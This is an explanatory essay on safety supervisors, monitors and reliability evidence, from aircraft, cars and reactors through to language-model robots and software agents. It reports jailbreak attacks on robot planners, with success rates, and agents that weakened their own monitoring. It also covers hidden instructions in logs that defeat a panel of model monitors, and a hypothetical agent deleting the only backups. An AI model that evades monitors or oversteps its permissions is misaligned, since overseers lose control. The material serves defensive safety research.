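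In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that neural networks had taken over control of the cooling equipment in working Google data centres. Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded options whose effects it could not predict with confidence. The local control system checked the settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI failed or an operator switched it off, the conventional cooling rules took over.

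DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when the system started. A later DeepMind study of two commercial buildings reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent. These figures measure the AI's performance, not how often the local checks rejected a command or what would have happened without those checks. Still, they show that a learned controller can be useful within tight limits. Cooling suits this arrangement because temperatures change slowly, thermometers are reliable, and the conventional rules had run the same equipment for years.

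### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the supervisor most people have come across, and tens of millions of cars now have it. It usually supervises a human driver, and any learned component is in the monitor that recognises vehicles and pedestrians.

In January 2025, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator published one of the largest studies of automatic emergency braking. The partnership compared cars with and without the system, using data on about 98 million vehicles, and found that it reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46 per cent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in models from 2021 to 2023. General changes in traffic or road safety do not distort this comparison, as they can a before-and-after one, but people who buy cars with the system may drive differently from those who don't.

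A reduction of about half is far below the 98 per cent claimed for Auto GCAS, but the two numbers measure different things. An impact slowed from 15 metres per second to 5 still counts as a crash in the study, although the people in both cars are much safer. Some of the gap does reflect a real difference in how well the systems prevent crashes. A car closing fast on another is much weaker evidence of an emergency than a fighter half a second from its last chance to pull up, because the driver may swerve at the last moment to overtake. The braking system will therefore often brake needlessly if it acts early, but may not prevent the crash if it waits.

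The same study found a smaller reduction, of 9 per cent, in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that pedestrian braking reduced crashes with pedestrians by 27 per cent overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night. The brakes work equally well in the dark, so the problem is probably in detecting pedestrians.

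### The ground and other aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory has also tried to prevent F-16s from hitting each other, as such collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. Like the system for avoiding the ground, the one its developers built begins a recovery at the last possible moment. They completed a successful flight-test programme in 2017, but several years later the laboratory still described the combined ground and air system as ready but not in service.

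A map gives the position of the ground, but another fighter may turn at any moment, so each aircraft has to know what the other is about to do. The test aircraft exchanged this information over a data link that was unsuitable for operational use, and the lack of a better one held the system back. Choosing a manoeuvre is also harder, because pulling up takes an aircraft away from the ground but may take it into the path of another aircraft. The system therefore has nine manoeuvres to choose from, and the two aircraft have to agree on a compatible pair. The developers also had to make sure that avoiding another aircraft would never send an F-16 into the ground.

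Auto GCAS guards against a hazard that engineers can define exactly and sensors normally locate well, and one manoeuvre nearly always avoids it. Emergency braking systems also have a reliable manoeuvre, but they often can't determine in time whether it is needed. A robotaxi that comes across a closed motorway lane may have none of these advantages, since it has to recognise the closure from cones and signs and then find somewhere safe to go.

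## How reliable is a supervisor, and can that be shown?

In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. A system that fails on average once in every 560 attempts would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

### What testing can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability after *n* failure-free trials. For 1,670 recoveries the bound is about 0.2 per cent. That is low enough to support the claim that Auto GCAS prevents 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions, as long as the test dives resembled real emergencies.

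The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation's target for the probability of a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per hour. Supporting that figure would take about 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from the bugs testers have already found. In a program they analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

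Testing faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts ten times a second needs about 1.1 million years of testing to reach the same target, while one that acts once a day needs 1.3 years.

Some protective devices act rarely. A reactor's shutdown system may face only a couple of demands a year, and each demand can be a separate test. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to support failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand this way, which by the rule above takes 30,000 trials without a failure. The tests must include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in service, and the testers need a sound way to tell whether each response was correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,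 likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that science can justify as "relatively modest".

Even a modest level of reliability is hard to show for a driverless car's supervisor, because nobody knows how often each kind of danger will arise on the road. A simulator can supply millions of trials, but the result is only as good as the simulator. Retraining the network also creates a new program, and the old trials may provide little evidence of its reliability.

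Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept reliability targets low enough to test or give up trying to establish reliability by experiment. Airliners still fly with critical software, and their record is good. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls, which use differently designed channels, have been used very widely with apparently no critical failure where the channels were diverse. That evidence became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years.

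### Why engineers cannot just multiply two failure rates

A supervisor seems to make safety easier to demonstrate, because engineers can test the primary controller and the monitor separately. If the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, multiplying the two rates gives one accident in a million hours. Tests could support both of the one-in-1,000 figures.

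However, the multiplication is correct only if the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the errors that this controller makes. The monitor's success with other dangers is not a reliable guide, because conditions that confuse the controller, such as fog, may also confuse the monitor.

Suppose two components each fail in one situation in 1,000. All the failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of situations, where each component fails a tenth of the time. Even if chance alone decides which of those hard situations each one gets wrong, both fail together in 1 per cent of them. Overall, that is one situation in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplication predicts. The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work, is

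P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The first term is the product of the two overall failure probabilities. Each θ is a component's chance of failing in a given situation, and the covariance measures how much the situations that are hard for one component are also hard for the other. In the example, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is about 10⁻⁴, so nearly all the risk comes from the covariance. The covariance could be negative if each component were strong where the other was weak. Engineers usually don't know its value and can't easily estimate it.

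*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

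The students had not copied from each other, and the same faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one small application, and that their result does not show that multiple versions are useless.

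In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

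Combining programs still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while three programs deciding by majority vote averaged 131 failures. But about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each, which is no better than a typical single program. An engineer who doesn't know which programs share a fault can't tell which kind of trio a system has.

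A controller and its monitor do different jobs, often with different sensors, so they may have less in common than programs written to one specification. But engineers would need to show this, and Butler and Finelli explain why tests can't show it for very rare failures. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

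### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. One of them had worked on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to believe it has no mistakes. Its second system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might plausibly have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely the simple system is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

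Applied to a supervisor, the argument has three steps:

1. An accident requires the controller to make a dangerous error and the monitor to miss it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the monitor must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it misses every error.
3. The monitor either has a design fault or does not, and this doesn't change from one hour to the next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that the monitor has a fault does not alter the chance that the controller will err in the next hour. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

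The accident rate is then at most

*f*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>,

where *f*<sub>A</sub> is the controller's rate of dangerous errors and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is not perfect. With one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and a 1 per cent chance of imperfection, the bound is one accident in 100,000 hours. No covariance appears in it, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails at the worst times.

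This bound averages two possibilities: a 99 per cent chance that the monitor will never miss a dangerous error, and a 1 per cent chance that the system is as bad as the controller alone. Every copy of the monitor has the same design, so the same case would apply to a whole fleet. In the second case, 1,000 machines running at once could have an accident every hour.

The assessors' beliefs can also bring dependence back. If they see the controller fail in a test, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood the problem, and that the monitor's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term *C* for causes that affect both parts. In their reactor example, the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, the simple system has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, and *C* is 10⁻⁵. The total is

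10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

The value of *C* comes from a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims, not from a measurement. *C* soon dominates the total as the other two figures improve. If both reach 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby use a similar term for parts, such as sensors, that a monitor shares with a continuously running controller, and they expect good design to make that term much smaller.

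Here, a "perfect" monitor is one that will never miss a dangerous error, however long it is in service. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but not enough, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for very simple, thoroughly analysed designs, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such figures. They exclude hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

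A monitor that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians will certainly miss some, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound equals the controller's error rate. Such a monitor may still be very useful, but engineers have to measure how useful it is with this controller. The argument works much better for the braking rule for a car approaching a wall, provided that the distance measurement is reliable.

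Clean tests provide surprisingly little support for perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a paper on two-channel protection systems, explain that a program with a tiny failure probability would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of clean tests does not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the requirement to "quasi-perfect", meaning that the failure probability is below some very small number ε. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the chance that the simple system is not even quasi-perfect, the bound per demand becomes

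ε(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>.

For a reactor expected to have 100 demands in its lifetime, a failure probability ε of 10⁻⁴ per demand gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure over that lifetime. That is almost as good as perfection for this purpose, and tests can help to support the 10⁻⁴ figure.

A monitor can also do harm by stepping in when nothing is wrong. One that always brakes never misses a danger, so it is perfect in the first sense and useless. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a second part to the risk:

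risk ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *f*<sub>A</sub>*p*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *f*<sub>B</sub>*p*₂).

The first part is the harm *c*₁ of a missed error times the rate of missed errors, where *p*₁ is the chance that the monitor can miss one. The second is the harm *c*₂ of a needless intervention times the rate of needless interventions. *p*₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, and *f*<sub>B</sub> is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover failures in shared parts.

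Suppose the first part, without *M*₁, is the earlier figure of one accident in 100,000 hours. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor has a false-alarm fault, and a faulty monitor would intervene needlessly every ten hours, the average rate is one needless intervention in 1,000 hours. If one in 100 of these causes an equally bad accident, the total risk doubles. Improving the controller would not reduce this second part.

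In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor had treated readings that high as impossible, flagged a failed data connection and reset it. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified.

### How retraining can lower coverage

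Engineers have to measure an imperfect monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous errors that it catches. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tests whether they can safely measure it once and keep using the figure as the controller improves.

Researchers trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. They paired it with a monitor that had no learned parts, which used a laser scanner to find obstacles and braked if the car was about to hit one. Each version of the network first drove without the monitor through the same 2,400 scenarios, which varied in route and traffic, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the runs with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before each crash, to count how many of those crashes it would have prevented.

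In ordinary traffic, coverage was 76 per cent for the first version and 57 per cent for the last. The last version was still safer than the first, with or without the monitor. But with the monitor on, it crashed more often than the second version at every level of traffic. The difference was greatest with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Twice the usual number of vehicles | Second version | Last version |
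|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last version had 26 per cent fewer crashes by itself, but the car as a whole had 18 per cent more. Across all levels of traffic, an engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed since the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the last version. The actual figure was 0.174.

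Retraining a controller to make fewer errors can increase accidents if the monitor catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. Suppose a controller makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors an hour and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour. If retraining halves the errors but the monitor catches only 70 per cent of those that remain, the rate rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour.

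In a million hours, the old controller made 1,000 errors, of which the monitor missed 100. The retrained one makes 500, of which the monitor misses 150. Retraining must have added errors that the monitor misses, or made existing ones more frequent. Removing errors alone might have lowered coverage (the share of errors the monitor catches), but it could not have caused more accidents. Engineers should therefore watch the rate of missed errors as well as coverage.

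Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common. Their simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres. The monitor also couldn't cause a crash in their tests, which left out one way that changing the controller can make the system less safe. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't just assume in a safety case that a better controller makes a safer system. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a controller on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. That seems plausible, since the controller would learn to avoid exactly the errors that the monitor can catch.

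The proposed remedy is to test the controller and monitor together after every change. This is sound, but it loses much of the saving from testing them separately. A perfect monitor would avoid the problem, because its coverage would be 100 per cent whatever the controller does.

### False alarms

Supervisors check so often that even a tiny false alarm rate matters. A supervisor that checks a self-driving car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car stops needlessly about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 360 needless stops a day. If each car needs its supervisor to intervene once in 1,000 hours, there will be 36 false alarms for every genuine one.

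The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Requiring three alarms in a row adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but they tend to persist from one check to the next, as missed detections do. The benefit is therefore smaller, and designers may want to wait longer.

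On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what the car's software did, including the full-second wait that Uber had chosen.

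| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a bicycle is in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
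| 0.02 s | The human operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 39 mph (17 metres per second) |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not detect that she was walking across the road. When it detected the emergency, it began "action suppression", a one-second pause that Uber had introduced because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began, and she was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone.

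After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the car did not try to reduce the force of the impact, although braking would have made a large difference. If the car had slowed at 7 metres per second squared, Uber's limit, from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 8 metres per second. This estimate ignores both the time brakes need to build up force and the extra time she would have had to get clear.

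The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

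The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's concern about needless braking was reasonable. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although not necessarily because the test car had braked. Uber's mistake was to reduce false alarms by turning off protection without adequately replacing it. Braking moderately during the pause would have made a false alarm less harmful without ignoring a real one. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system on and allowed its own software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

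### Dangers that nobody specified

Uber's software also had a gap that measuring its failure rate might not have revealed. According to the NTSB, its design did not consider people who cross the road away from a crossing. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, has long argued that software can be highly reliable and still unsafe. It may do exactly what a specification requires when that specification is wrong or leaves out a danger. A failure rate measures departures from the specification, so it does not include such cases.

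Littlewood and Rushby describe a February 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It issued the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to prevent false alarms.

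The system had a second computer and an independent warning, but both relied on the same mistaken idea of what a healthy computer was. Each part could still have produced excellent results when tested against its own requirements.

A supervisor's specification can be much shorter than the controller's, and therefore easier to get right. The rule "always leave enough room to stop" fits on one line, whereas nobody can write down everything that good driving involves. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored properties from the safety case for the whole system instead of from the requirements of its parts. For the A340, they would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have raised the alarm much earlier, and they think it unlikely to cause false alarms.

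The reply works less well when a few physical quantities can't define the danger. For example, a rule about stopping distance would not have kept robotaxis out of closed motorway lanes. The term *C* can include the chance that the specification is wrong, but assessors have to choose its value by judgement, and they can't list dangers they have not thought of. Reports of incidents and near misses can reveal some of these dangers, but only after each kind has occurred at least once.

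### Attacks on the safety system

A monitor can be much less reliable under attack than in ordinary service, because an attacker chooses situations deliberately. If a monitor misses one dangerous situation in 10,000, its failure probability may be 10⁻⁴ in ordinary service, but it is 1 against an attacker who knows which situation the monitor misses and can bring it about.

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers meant to shut down a Saudi Arabian petrochemical plant in an emergency. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a problem and shut the plant down. If the attackers had reprogrammed the controllers unnoticed, the plant could have kept running normally with no working protection, and records of past failures would have given no warning.

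The "possibly perfect" argument is part of a reply, because an attacker can't find a situation that the monitor handles wrongly if the monitor has no design faults. In the earlier example, an attacker who can make the controller fail at will raises its failure probability to 1, so the bound rises from *f*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> to *p*<sub>B</sub>. A 1 per cent chance that the monitor can be beaten is far worse than one accident in 100,000 hours, but much better than relying on a monitor with known gaps.

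This protects only against attacks through the situations that the monitor has to judge. An attacker may also falsify the monitor's measurements, as in the phone network example, or replace its program. A small monitor that does one job is easier to protect from these attacks because it can run on its own computer, with no connection through which outsiders can send it commands and a physical switch that blocks remote changes to its program. This isolation makes it harder to correct a mistake across a whole fleet, so designers have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of leaving a known fault in place.

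Isolation does not prevent an attacker from setting off the supervisor. Someone who can send the same false signal to a thousand cars could make them all brake and block a city. Requiring two different sensors to agree before the car stops would make this harder, but an attacker who can blind either sensor could then prevent a necessary stop. A majority vote among three sensors would withstand an attack on any one of them. Where that is not enough, the best protection is a fallback that does little harm when someone triggers it needlessly, such as slowing down and pulling over instead of stopping abruptly.

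## Can language models and software agents be supervised in the same way?

The braking rule for the car approaching a wall works whatever controls the car, so the proof would still hold if a language model were driving. But people give language models open-ended tasks in ordinary words, and many of the possible harms, such as a delivery robot blocking an emergency exit, have nothing to do with stopping distance.

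When a language model acts on computers instead of moving a machine, more of the assumptions behind a supervisor's guarantee come into doubt.

| Assumption | Planning for a robot or vehicle | Acting on computers |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | Physics predicts the motion, but not which actions people would consider harmful | Programs follow exact rules, but engineers seldom have a model of how a change will affect the organisation that relies on them |
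| The state is known | Sensors measure it, with errors | A supervisor can read files and settings exactly, but may have no record of what they are for |
| The backup works | The machine can usually stop | Waiting is often safe, but nothing can recall leaked data or restore files that have no copy |
| The computation is on time | A language model may be slow, so a faster supervisor has to prevent collisions | A few seconds' delay rarely matters |
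| The primary controller has no other route to the actuators | Engineers can connect the motors to the supervisor alone | The agent may have passwords, a command line and access to the supervisor's own settings |

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, October 2026). Designers therefore can't assume that only the supervisor has access to the actuators.

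### Turning a written rule into a check on a robot's plan

In many robots, a language model chooses high-level steps such as "go to the loading bay", and conventional software moves the wheels. A Simplex supervisor or a safety filter can therefore work underneath the language model and prevent collisions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division, in which language models help to build maps and plans while a monitor and a verified backup controller keep the machine safe.

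A supervisor that measures only distances and speeds will not detect a blocked exit. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, add a check on the plan itself, called RoboGuard. It works in five steps:

1. The designer writes safety rules in ordinary language and lists the robot's commands, such as *goto*. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
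2. As the robot explores, it builds a map of the regions it can enter, the paths between them, and the objects and people it has found.
3. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies each rule to the current map and writes the result in temporal logic. If region 3 is the doorway of an emergency exit, the formula might be **G** ¬*goto*(region 3), or "at every step, do not go to region 3".
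4. A conventional program turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows. This example needs only two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken".
5. The program feeds in the plan one step at a time. Going to region 1 leaves the automaton in "rule kept", but going to region 3 moves it to "rule broken", and no arrow leads back. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the program discards the plan and keeps only the safety formula.

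The formulas change with the map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard generated a formula that barred it from going to that person.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the generated formula, whatever plan the first language model proposes. The proof covers only the last two steps, and nothing guarantees that the formula generated in step 3 matches what the designer meant. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. If it doesn't, the automaton will approve a plan to fetch one for an attacker, because the plan satisfies the formula.

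The evidence that the whole arrangement is safe therefore comes only from tests. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried each version in three kinds of simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The harder attacks used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. RoboPAIR is a program that writes such prompts for robots.

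| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its internal state and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

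In a separate comparison, the researchers stopped the second model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas. The attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, and to 25.7 per cent when they also made the model's output more random, although the theorem held for every version.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Because only 35 requests were tested, the true success rate with RoboGuard on could still be as high as about 8 per cent. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true rate of needless refusals could be as high as one in four.

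RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and this kind of temporal logic treats the robot as moving from region to region, ignoring speed and momentum. A more detailed model would cover more dangers but take longer to check. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) discusses this trade-off between a model's fidelity, the computation it needs and the guarantees it can support.

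Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers check machine-written formulas for contradictions, trace the formulas to the original requirements and compare them with the system's observed behaviour. These checks should find a garbled formula but are less likely to reveal that a formula about hammers is missing.

### Approval gates for changes to computer systems

A software agent can do great damage with a command it has permission to give. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space for a company's database. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the only restore points in use. The company's access controls allow the command, and so would a typical fixed rule, such as one that blocks database changes outside maintenance hours.

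In He and Yu's design, the agent can't run the command itself. It submits a proposal that contains the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it read and its reason for the change. A panel of other language models with read-only access then votes, each in a role such as security auditor or database administrator. The system gives more weight to votes from models that have been reliable, lets certain roles veto a change, and requires stronger approval for changes with more serious consequences. A separate gate makes the change only after checking the signatures and the vote.

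He and Yu tested this on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure work. A single model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

A program can check that every change had the required votes, but the researchers have only measured how often the votes were right in test scenarios. The 0.3 per cent figure would be a statistical guarantee only if the agent's proposals in service resembled those scenarios. The figure also excludes scenarios that the researchers classed as ambiguous, and many disputes about safety in service are likely to concern changes of that kind.

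The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three models each missed 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, all three would miss the same change about 0.6 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and 18.5 per cent of the time if they always erred together. He and Yu use past votes to estimate how correlated the models' errors are, and assume that models from the same family fail together without evidence otherwise. An attacker can still make all the models fail together by hiding instructions in a log file that they all have to read.

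An error rate of 0.3 per cent may also be too high for a busy agent. If the agent proposes one unsafe change a day, the gate will approve one about every 11 months, and more often if the agent can reword and resubmit what the panel rejects.

### Fixed rules and recovery

Rule enforcement is faster and easier to inspect than a panel. Researchers at Singapore Management University built AgentSpec, a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent is about to delete files and the folder contains backups, a rule might require a person's approval first. Other responses stop the agent or substitute a different action. In the researchers' tests on agents that write and run code, AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 per cent of cases.

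Engineers could prove that such a program applies its rules to every action it receives. The 90 per cent figure comes from measurement rather than proof, because it depends on which rules people thought to write and how well the conditions detect danger. For example, a rule triggered by a delete command may miss a script that empties the same folder. Most such rules also check one action at a time, whereas a shield accounts for what could happen afterwards.

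Refusing an action is not always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton therefore recast guardrails as safety filters that steer the agent towards recovery.

Suppose an agent runs an online shop with £1,000 in the bank and a £900 bill due next week, and proposes to spend £500 on stock that may not sell in time. A rule against overdrafts would allow the purchase because the balance stays positive. But the shop might then be unable to pay the bill, just as a car can be 10 metres from a wall and already moving too fast to stop. A safety filter would cut the purchase to £100, leaving enough to pay the bill.

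Nobody can write down a formula for the safe set of most software agents, so the researchers trained a network to estimate how close the agent will come to failure, as in the learned filter for humanoid robots. The network uses the language model's internal representation of the situation, and the filter replaces actions predicted to lead to failure. In simulated driving and online commerce, the filter steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance, but this result is also only empirical, not proven.

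### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would have powerful AI systems act only when there is a quantitative guarantee that the result is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build this guarantee from three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
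- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car approaching a wall, the method uses the equations of motion, the rule that the car must never touch the wall, and the induction proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to household robots, medical diagnosis and data centre management.

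In one version, the AI system must submit a proof with each answer, and a gatekeeper checks the proof before the answer takes effect. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. People would then need to understand only the checker, the model and the specification, however complex the AI system became.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part. Their scale for world models runs from no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a verified abstraction of the laws of physics. They give a low rank to specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI, and a higher rank to hand-written formal rules. By these standards, the panel that votes on cloud changes has no explicit world model and a weak specification. RoboGuard has a strong verifier, but a language model writes its specification.

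The guarantee weakens if the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000. One response is to approve the system for a short time and require a new proof before it may continue.

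### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can write a trustworthy model of surroundings that include people, markets or living cells. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that it includes everything that could happen. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for the safety proof.

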